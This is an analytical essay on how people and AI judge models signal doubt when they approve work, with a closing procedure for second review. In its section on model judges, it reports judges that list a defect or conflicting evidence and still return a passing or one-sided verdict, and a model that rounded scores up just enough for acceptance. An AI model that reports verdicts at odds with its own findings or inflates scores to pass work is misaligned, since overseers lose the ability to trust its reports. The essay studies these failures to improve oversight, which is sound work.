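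Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
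| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. People took longest to read the log but approved fewer unsafe requests with the organised display, which was quicker to read, so time alone is again weak evidence of how well they checked.

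Confidence ratings also became more accurate as the displays improved, but nearly all of the improvement came from people making better decisions. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right decision, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the organised display. Someone who always stated the group's average accuracy, regardless of the request, would have scored 0.217 and 0.155. The ratings therefore did little to separate right decisions from wrong ones with either display.

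### Approval without scrutiny

All of these experiments gave people a reason to look carefully, which everyday use of coding agents may not. When Anthropic made automatic screening the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it reported that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users can therefore push back when they are asked about something they care about. However, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily spotted a danger and may just want the work done another way.

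To see whether people would approve a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but it may partly reflect differences between testers. If testers who click quickly also get through more requests, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

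Anthropic published these results to support its own product. It reports that the automatic screening blocked 89% of the same commands, but the comparison is biased towards the screening if paid testers are less careful than real users. The company published no response times, so we can't tell whether the 910 people who approved the command paused first.

Knowing when in a session someone approved a command would help little in choosing which approvals to recheck. By Anthropic's figures, people let through about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later. Fatigue makes reviewers worse, but they miss most dangerous commands even early on. If dangerous commands are equally common throughout, a late approval is only about 1.14 times as likely as an early one to involve a dangerous command.

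*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Someone who reviews the code carefully can still unknowingly approve a command that deletes files or reads a password, because such actions may leave no trace in the code.

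Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful, either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that general worry about AI seldom turns into doubt about a particular request, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. Experience with an agent may reduce such doubt. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise the agent less as their confidence in it grew.

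Some people skip the checks on purpose. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such a person may feel in general that they ought to check, but they have no suspicion about the specific item.

### Doubt kept silent or never formed

Some reviewers keep specific doubts to themselves. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud sessions, one programmer reasoned, "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct". A form that recorded only the verdict would have missed that doubt.

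Beck and colleagues found further evidence by randomly assigning some workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers flagged fewer figures and missed more of the real errors, which suggests that some of them would have objected if doing so had taken no extra work. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no worse, so some of the objections they withheld must have been mistaken.

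People also approve things they have said they don't want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time and took about eight seconds per decision.

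Another group in Yan's study set standing rules first, and most of them told the assistant to ask before acting. It then asked about 56 actions of a kind that the same people had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, since $12 for travel insurance is easier to accept than "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". If they still had reservations, their earlier answers would be better evidence of them than a pause, and software can compare those answers with the approval.

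Records of ordinary chats can't show how common silent doubt is. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these conversations consisted of a single question and answer. The user may have believed a false answer, or seen that it was false and closed the window.

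The coding experiment allows a rough estimate of how many misses occurred without doubt, because it recorded both what people did and how confident they felt. In nine of the 43 misses, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them, including four in which they recognised it. In nine misses, they rated their confidence at 3 or lower. Even if these two groups do not overlap, they total 18, so at least 25 of the 43 misses (58%) showed neither sign of doubt. The true share without doubt may well be higher, since a rating of 3 does not indicate strong doubt and some of the participants who recognised the defect may have believed they had fixed it.

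When flaws look plausible, then, the main problem is that reviewers never doubt the work. With permission requests, many people seem not to judge at all. The experiment used short tasks and defects chosen to pass the checks, and unspoken doubt might be more common among experts who know a project well and feel pressure to approve. But if a company had sent all code with a confidence rating of 3 or lower to a second reviewer, it would have rechecked only nine of the 43 faulty handovers.

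## Doubt in AI models that act as reviewers

AI systems produce far more output than people can check, so developers often have other models grade it. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues note in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) that these judge models supply training signals for new models and rankings that inform deployment decisions. A judge model receives instructions and one or more outputs, often writes some reasoning, and returns a score or a verdict such as "pass". Its responses can contain signs that a verdict is unreliable, whether or not the model feels anything.

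### Five measures of a judge's uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. The *verdict probability* is the probability of the token for the chosen verdict. *Agreement across runs* is how often the judge returns the same verdict when it reviews the same item several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Reasoning length* is the number of tokens before the verdict, and is the nearest equivalent to response time. *Stated confidence* is a number the judge writes when asked how confident it is.

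The fifth measure uses the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small statistical model trained on past items with known answers to predict from these activations whether a verdict is right.

In this invented example, a judge passes two summaries.

| Measure | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict probability | 0.98 | 0.56 |
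| "Pass" verdicts in ten runs | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning length | 200 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 90% |
| Probe's estimate that the verdict is right | 96% | 52% |

A record of verdicts alone would show no difference between the summaries. Most of these measures would send summary B to second review, but a rule based on stated confidence might not.

### How well the measures predict errors

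Researchers often score these measures by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as they do people's confidence ratings. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) compared several measures on one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which checked whether summaries were consistent with news articles and whether evidence supported factual claims.

| Measure | Summaries | Factual claims |
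|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning length | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Contradictions and other features of the reasoning | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Verdict probability failed because it was above 0.999 for almost every item. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports the same problem, with a lowest verdict probability of 0.99998 across 279 responses. The paper explains that a judge that reasons first has usually settled on a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token only copies it.

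Reasoning length has the same weakness as human response time. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small models solve each maths problem ten times. On the same problem, wrong answers averaged over 5,500 more tokens of reasoning than right ones. The basic drift-diffusion model predicts no such difference between right and wrong answers to equally hard items. But *U-Space* (2026) reports that the reasoning lengths for right and wrong answers overlap too much for length alone to show whether a single answer is right.

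Stated confidence may have become much more informative. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured an AUROC of only 0.55 for GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.83 to 0.91 for GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks. The tasks differed, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on one benchmark and 25% on another came with a stated confidence of at least 90%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%. On chatbot answers with no reference text to check them against, three judges were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. Sending low-confidence verdicts to second review would have caught few of their errors.

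Radharapu and colleagues found that probes gave more realistic confidence levels. On tasks with objective answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for one judge built on Llama 70B was 13 percentage points for stated confidence, 21 for agreement across ten runs and 2.5 for the probe. The probe also needed about a tenth of the computing of ten runs. On an easier benchmark, it did slightly worse than stated confidence because it underestimated the judge's accuracy. As with people's ratings, realistic confidence levels don't necessarily help separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

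### Passing uncertain cases on

An organisation can accept an AI judge's decision when the judge's confidence is high and pass the item on when it isn't. In the system Jung and colleagues designed, a cheap model judges each item first, and the items it is uncertain about go to stronger models. If the strongest model is also uncertain, the system abstains and a person can decide.

The user chooses a target, for example that 90% of accepted verdicts should match the majority of human annotators. Accepting every verdict with at least 90% confidence met this target in only 42% of 1,000 trials on summaries, because GPT-4-turbo was overconfident.

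Jung and colleagues instead set the threshold using about 500 items that people have labelled. The table gives an invented example for one judge.

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The upper limit allows for luck in the sample. If the judge's true rate of disagreement at the 0.95 threshold were 7.6%, the chance of seeing five or fewer disagreements in 120 verdicts would be only 10%. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it until the upper limit rises above 10%. It therefore chooses 0.90, even though the observed rate at 0.85 also looks acceptable.

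Because this procedure stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad one by chance, as it normally would. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only by wrongly passing the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 90% probability of meeting the target. In the trials on summaries, it did so 90.8% of the time. The system accepted 56% of the items, and cheaper models than GPT-4-turbo judged more than half of those.

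The guarantee assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the kind of items the system will judge later. A new model or type of request can break this assumption. The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on some models' outputs and tested it on others', but *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites later work in which similar guarantees failed until researchers checked them again on the new data.

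A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers agreement, not missed defects. When defects are rare, a judge that confidently passes everything would easily meet a 90% agreement target without catching any. An organisation that wants to limit misses would have to calibrate on defective items, which usually means planting defects.

The savings can still be large. Li and colleagues used JEV, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for a list of possible verdicts, as a first judge. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, sending the 31% with uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for every pair, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets of tasks, matching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy required sending it 74% of the pairs, which cut the cost by only a quarter.

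### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

A judge model sometimes describes a defect in an item while reasoning about it, then passes the item. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) labels a response "YES but negative" when the judge approves code but explains why it is wrong. The study uses a second model to look for such contradictions, not to judge the code. These contradictions are the closest parallel to unreported doubt in people, except that the model's objection is already in the record.

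*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a model that audited research packages with planted defects. In 22 of 23 cases it correctly marked one type of defect as critical, but it didn't lower the score as far as the scoring guide required. It also rounded the overall score up just enough for acceptance in 17 of 23 packages. The paper suggests having models list their findings and letting ordinary software calculate the verdict.

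Xu tested for this kind of mismatch in fact-checking. Judges read a claim and evidence, then chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict 44 times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 45 times. Xu then gave each model the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence supported both sides, with a quotation for each.

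| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" where the model had wrongly given a one-sided verdict | 66% | 62% |
| "Yes" where its one-sided verdict was right | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | About 9 | About 5 |

One extra question therefore separated these errors from correct verdicts fairly well. This result doesn't show that the model used the same information when it gave its first verdict, because the question directed it to look for conflict. Two other models failed Xu's checks on whether the question worked, and nobody independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

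In a second test, Xu had the judges list the evidence on each side and then give a verdict in the same conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of them it had just listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts.

Confidence was much less useful for finding these errors. In a panel of three older models, average confidence was 0.90 for one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.93 for correct one-sided verdicts. Dissent within the panel was more useful. In 13 of 27 errors, two models outvoted a third that had declined to take a side, just as a majority of annotators can outvote the one who notices a problem.

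Qi and colleagues turn such contradictions into a score. Suppose a judge checks three claims in an AI-written profile of a job candidate. It finds support in the candidate's CV for five years of Python and for a certificate, but not for leading a team of 12, and it passes the profile anyway. Two of the three steps agree with the verdict, so the alignment score is 0.67. The score is harder to interpret when the judge rejects a profile. One invented claim is enough to fail a profile, so a correct rejection may follow several favourable steps.

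Their full method combines this score with other features of the reasoning, such as whether the judge's quotations appear in the source. On three factual and relevance checks with GPT-5.4-mini, it flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors, which implies likelihood ratios of roughly 5 to 11. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best. The errors include wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals.

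Many errors involve no detectable contradiction. In Qi and colleagues' fact-checking test, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment score of at least 0.8, so the reasoning was mostly consistent but wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) similarly found that 65.8% of the explanations for wrong verdicts supported those verdicts.

A criticism in the reasoning may also be mistaken. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed that an answer relied on an outdated clause in a document. Two judges caught 62% and 76% of the faults when any criticism counted as a catch, but only 33% and 24% when the criticism had to give the right reason. The judges also criticised many correct answers, so an organisation that sent every criticised item to second review would recheck a lot of sound work.

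### Information in the activations

A judge model's activations may separate good items from bad ones better than its verdicts do. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judge models on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was worse. The verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same models' activations matched them 84.6% of the time.

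Much of this gap arose because the better answer in the test was usually shorter. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and similar features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard factual and reasoning questions, verdicts scored 54.5% and probes 54.8%. Probes also gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time.

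Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a similar but uneven pattern. Their measure of agreement with experts is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the model Gemma 3, a probe raised agreement on how well a summary hung together from 0.50 to 0.68. But agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on whether the summary contradicted its source, the criterion closest to factual error. For Qwen 3.5, agreement on that criterion rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The probes also had the advantage of learning from 1,280 expert-rated summaries, while nobody adjusted the judges' own scores to match the experts.

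Sometimes the missing information is available without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question in a test and so was right exactly half the time, but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the items with an accuracy of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. In signal detection theory, this means the model could tell the items apart but had its threshold in the wrong place.

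None of these results shows that a judge "knew" an item was bad and hid it, because, as Mukherjee and Sitaram point out, a probe can extract information the judge never used to reach its verdict. The radiologists who looked slightly longer at nodules they didn't report might be a human equivalent.

### Model judges compared with people

Model judges avoid some of the problems with human signals. They don't get interrupted by phone calls, tire after 50 requests or worry about annoying a colleague. An organisation can also send a judge the same item ten times, and it will have no memory of the earlier runs, whereas a person would remember their first answer.

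A model's signals depend heavily on its instructions and training. When Li and colleagues sent JEV repeated requests, it gave the same verdict all 96 times, but it changed 4 of 48 verdicts when they reworded the instructions. Xu's original prompt strongly encouraged judges to use the "conflicting" label, and four judges still gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. With a neutral prompt, they did so on 59% to 64%. An organisation would need to recheck its thresholds whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

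Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the errors JEV made with the most confidence and asked three other models to judge the same items. The other models' verdicts repeated JEV's error 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap may reflect faulty human labels or an unclear scoring guide, but agreement among these judges was weak evidence that they were right.

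Passing JEV's uncertain cases to one of these models therefore saved money but added little accuracy. Even with the best possible thresholds, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Neither low confidence nor disagreement reveals a mistake that every judge makes confidently, so an organisation also needs people or automatic tests to check some of the verdicts its judges agree on.

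## Why doubts go unspoken and how a review process can collect them

People who approve something despite a doubt can often explain afterwards why they kept quiet. Researchers have interviewed office workers, doctors, nurses and programmers about this, and a review process could remove many of the obstacles they describe.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and many gave more than one reason.

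| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of being labelled a complainer or troublemaker | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that nothing would change | 25% |
| Fear of punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

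The order of the reasons means little, because a gap of 2.5 percentage points represents one person. Many of the concerns also differed from a reviewer's doubts. The most common was a colleague's or boss's poor performance.

Hospital studies are more relevant, since they often involve doubts about a specific action, such as giving a drug that might be the wrong one. For *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) interviewed 32 doctors and nurses in Swiss cancer units. Nearly all said hierarchy made it hard to speak up. Junior staff questioned their own judgement when the person making the apparent mistake had far more experience. Someone checking an AI model's tax advice might also question their own judgement if they believe the model is more reliable on tax law than they are.

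Twenty of the 32 said the main barrier was not wanting to humiliate a colleague in front of patients or other staff. A reviewer may similarly hesitate to embarrass a colleague who submitted a language model's work, even though the model itself can't be humiliated.

The doctors and nurses also weighed the danger to the patient against the drawbacks of speaking up. They were much more willing to question a drug error than a lapse in hygiene. They spoke up mainly to protect a particular patient, and nobody mentioned protecting future patients. When a mistake happened too quickly to stop, they rarely discussed it afterwards. This is discouraging for AI labelling, where a labeller's choices mostly affect strangers who will use a future model.

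Some people stay silent because they expect that speaking up will change nothing. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of rehabilitation staff, 38% named ineffectiveness as a barrier, compared with 26% for the presence of patients and 25% for a colleague's unpredictable reaction. *Speaking up about patient safety concerns* surveyed 118 nursing students. Most had noticed safety problems, but the majority had stayed silent, and the more advanced students were less likely to speak up. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole explanation. Students may learn during their training that speaking up is pointless, although a single survey can't show that anyone changed.

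Explaining a doubt also takes time. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction for each one.

Sometimes the reviewer can't say what the problem is. In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues asked programmers what confuses them when they review code and what they do about it. Common causes were unfamiliar code and changes that came with no explanation of their purpose. Some programmers responded by blindly approving the change. A longer study by Ebert, Castor and Novielli lists 30 reasons for confusion, so a form with five categories of problem would leave many confused reviewers with nothing suitable to select.

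### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews are good for finding out what discourages people from speaking up, but much worse for estimating how often reviewers keep a doubt to themselves when they approve something, because people can describe only the doubts they remember. Their explanations may also be wrong. Schwappach and Gehring warn that staff may have decided only afterwards that the risk was low, to justify having said nothing.

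The people who answer surveys may also be unusual. Ebert and colleagues sent their first survey to 4,645 addresses and got 17 valid responses. They also analysed 307 comments in which reviewers had expressed confusion. In the first comparison, only 6 topics appeared in both the survey answers and the comments, with 19 only in the survey and 10 only in the comments. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a programmer who approves a confusing change to get rid of it may leave no comment.

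None of these studies covered people who label data for AI companies, whose reasons may differ. Labellers who work alone from home have fewer colleagues to offend, but those who are paid per item lose money when they stop to explain a doubt.

Watching people at work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memory. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* (Gardezi, Lingard and colleagues, 2009) draws on observations of just over 700 operations in Toronto. In one, a surgeon cleaned a patient's skin with a solution that is invisible when dry. A nurse asked whether he had done it, asked whether he was sure, and then said "Really?" He said yes each time, and she said "Okay". Her tone and raised eyebrows suggested that she wasn't convinced, but a checklist would have recorded only that the patient was ready.

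Gardezi and colleagues caution that silence can also be a tactic. When a trainee surgeon kept putting off a question about the position of a patient's arms, a nurse stopped asking and had the senior surgeon paged. An observer who treated every silence as a suppressed doubt would have misunderstood why she stopped asking.

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) tested experimentally whether a surgeon's behaviour can cause trainees to stay silent. In the study, 55 medical students learned to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important and told others to do as he said and save their questions. He later told everyone to cut without burning. Among the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) questioned the instruction and didn't cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged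 students.

If both groups noticed the mistake equally often, at least about 14 of the discouraged students noticed it and cut anyway. The number would be lower if the surgeon's manner also made them pay less attention. Either way, a few sentences from the person in charge strongly affected whether students objected.

### Hospital channels for raising a concern

Some hospitals let a nurse call the rapid response team because they are worried. Others make worry one item in a points system, so a nurse usually also needs abnormal vital signs to make the call. Douw and colleagues point out that the second approach makes early calls less likely. Seven of the studies they reviewed reported nurses worrying before vital signs got worse. A company would make the same mistake if it counted a reviewer's doubt only when an automatic test had also failed, because it would miss every defect the tests don't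 cover.

England has introduced a much larger scheme called Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not acted on her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. Staff must now ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also call for a rapid review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

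The table shows the calls between September 2024 and March 2026, from NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

About 58% of the calls about acute deterioration led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Many of the other calls were also useful, including 3,340 that raised clinical concerns such as delayed tests or medication problems.

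The scheme also seems to find patients whom standard scores miss. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. For 81% of these calls, the score was too low to trigger a review. More than two-thirds of those low-scoring calls (1,248) led to a transfer or other change in treatment.

The 81% figure overstates how often the scores fail, because patients with high scores should already have been reviewed, giving their families less reason to call. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether some of these patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. The figures show that callers often had good reason to worry, but not how many lives the scheme saved.

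Hospitals received 1,180 calls under Martha's Rule in March 2026. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so that is less than one call per 1,000 admissions, although not every ward takes part yet. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar service for six years. The service used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient's condition, but publicity for Martha's Rule has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants hospitals to provide other routes for those calls. An AI company that adds a button for doubts should also give reviewers somewhere else to report a broken form or an unclear instruction.

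An early evaluation at three hospitals found that patients needed to hear more about what staff had done after a call, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). People who hear nothing may conclude that calling is pointless. In the evaluation's survey of 2,047 members of the public, only 32% had heard of the scheme, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. A new channel may therefore mostly help people who already find it fairly easy to speak up.

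The government is expanding Martha's Rule before a fuller evaluation of its outcomes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announces the extension to all maternity services, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that accident and emergency departments will follow by March 2028.

### Forms that leave room for doubt

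The simplest change to an approval form is to replace yes or no with a scale. The evidence for this is mixed. Nurses' worry scores at the Mayo Clinic were highly informative, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident about most of the defects they missed, so a scale would not have recorded any doubt about those.

The wording of the question might also matter. The nurses rated their worry about a patient, while the programmers rated their confidence in a solution they were handing over. "How worried are you about this item?" may be easier to answer honestly than "How confident are you?", which could sound like a question about the reviewer's competence. A company could test this by randomly assigning each reviewer one of the two questions.

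Another option is a "something is off" button that sends an item to second review without requiring a reason. It should help reviewers who are short of time or can't name the problem. The closest parallels with known results are Martha's Rule and Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, in which an Escape key let people correct many of their misses. Neither directly tests such a button in AI review.

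A signal of doubt may not help the second reviewer much if it doesn't show where to look. The trainee radiologists in the earlier experiment improved only when circles showed them where to look again. The form should therefore let reviewers click on the line or sentence that bothers them, even if they can't explain why.

When several people review the same item, they should write down their doubts before discussing it. In Milliken and colleagues' study, 26 of the 34 employees who had kept a concern to themselves indicated that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Suppose three members of a panel share a doubt, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a meeting but an 80% chance of writing it in a private note. If they act independently, the chance that the doubt goes unreported is 34% in the meeting and less than 1% in the notes.

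Those percentages are invented, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotation study showed that collecting notes first is practical. Notes written in advance also preserve doubts that a reviewer might drop after hearing a confident colleague.

### A procedure for AI review

An organisation that wants to use these signals could start by having its review software record when a reviewer opens an item, when they give a verdict, and any edits they make along the way, such as changing "reject" to "approve" or deleting a comment. The software should ignore time when the review window is inactive and, if possible, separate time spent reading from time spent deciding.

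It would then compare each reviewer with their own usual pace. Review times tend to include a few very long ones, so it helps to use logarithms:

*z* = (ln *t* − *m*) / *s*

Here *t* is the reviewer's time on this item, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of their recent times on items of similar length and type. Suppose two reviewers each take 150 seconds over an item, and *s* is 0.5 for both. The one who typically takes 60 seconds gets a *z* of 1.8, which is unusually slow, while the one who typically takes 120 seconds gets 0.4, which is ordinary.

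To test whether slowness or any other sign indicates a defect, the organisation needs items with known answers. It can plant realistic defects of several kinds in some items, and have experts thoroughly check a random set of ordinary items to find sound ones for comparison. Of the items with planted defects, only those that reviewers approve are useful here, because the aim is to learn what reviewers do when they let a defect through. The organisation also has to remove the planted defects before anyone uses the items.

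Suppose reviewers approve 200 seeded defects and 1,000 sound items, and a sign of hesitation appears on 80 of the defects (40%) and 100 of the sound items (10%). The likelihood ratio is 4, with a plausible range of about 3.1 to 5.2. If reviewers had approved only 20 defects and the sign appeared on eight of them, the ratio would still be 4, but the range would widen to about 2.3 to 7.1.

Signs often overlap, so their ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied. If slowness and low confidence each have a ratio of 4 and are independent among defective items and among sound ones, an item with both has a ratio of 16. If reviewers are slow on exactly the items they feel unsure about, the ratio for both is still 4. The organisation can estimate the combined ratio by counting how often seeded defects and sound items show both signs.

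The most doubtful approvals then go to second review, up to the number the organisation has capacity for. Second reviewers shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided, and their queue should include some randomly chosen items so that they don't assume everything in it is suspicious. They also need the power to stop an item. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Their framework also includes people who watch for patterns over time. These people could investigate if reviewers kept having doubts about one type of output.

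Finally, the organisation should audit a random sample of the unmarked approvals, since it would otherwise miss defects that made no reviewer hesitate.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 10,000 approved items are defective, and a signal marks 40% of the defective items and 10% of the sound ones. It marks 40 defective and 990 sound items, so second reviewers have 1,030 to read. A random sample of that size would contain about 10 defective items. The signal misses 60 defective items, which are among the 8,970 unmarked ones.

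Second reviewers miss things too. The table assumes that they catch 60% of the defects they see.

| Items sent to second review | Items read | Defects among them | Defects caught | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,030 | 10 | 6 | 94 |
| Marked items | 1,030 | 40 | 24 | 76 |
| Every item | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

With the signal, second reviewers read about 43 items for each defect they catch, compared with 167 without it. If each item takes ten minutes, that is about 7 hours per defect instead of 28. The signal would be worth using if, for example, fixing a defect after release typically takes more than a day's work, but three-quarters of the defects would still remain.

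The 60% catch rate should come from tests on defects that a first reviewer has already approved, since these are likely to be harder to spot than average. If second reviewers catch only 31%, they will find about 12 of the 40 marked defects. If they also wrongly reject 2% of sound items, they will raise about 20 false alarms in the marked pile, compared with 24 real catches at the 60% rate.

A random sample of 500 unmarked items would contain about three defects, and the auditors might catch two. From those two, the organisation could estimate only that between about 7 and 216 defects remain among the unmarked items. If it audited 500 from each of ten such batches and found 20 defects in total, the range would narrow to about 37 to 92 per batch. An organisation should therefore combine its audits over several months before deciding that the unmarked items are safe.

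The example assumes a better signal than we would expect from most of the experiments, with a *d* of about 1 in the earlier formula. A high likelihood ratio isn't enough on its own, because a signal that marks 4% of defects and 1% of sound items also has a ratio of 4 but would find only four defects.

Signals are also less useful when defects are common. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in approved changes. If 54% of approved items were defective, the signal in the example would raise the share of defective items in second review from 54% to 82%, an increase of about half, compared with an almost fourfold increase when 1% are defective. An organisation with a defect rate near 54% should improve its first review before worrying about hesitation.

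### Asking for doubt or inferring it

Asking people about their doubts has generally worked better than timing their responses, as it did in Janssen and colleagues' experiment. Results from Martha's Rule are also somewhat encouraging. When a patient's answer to the daily question prompted a call about deterioration, 80% of the calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 71% when staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this because NHS England reports the answers only for patients about whom such a call was made.

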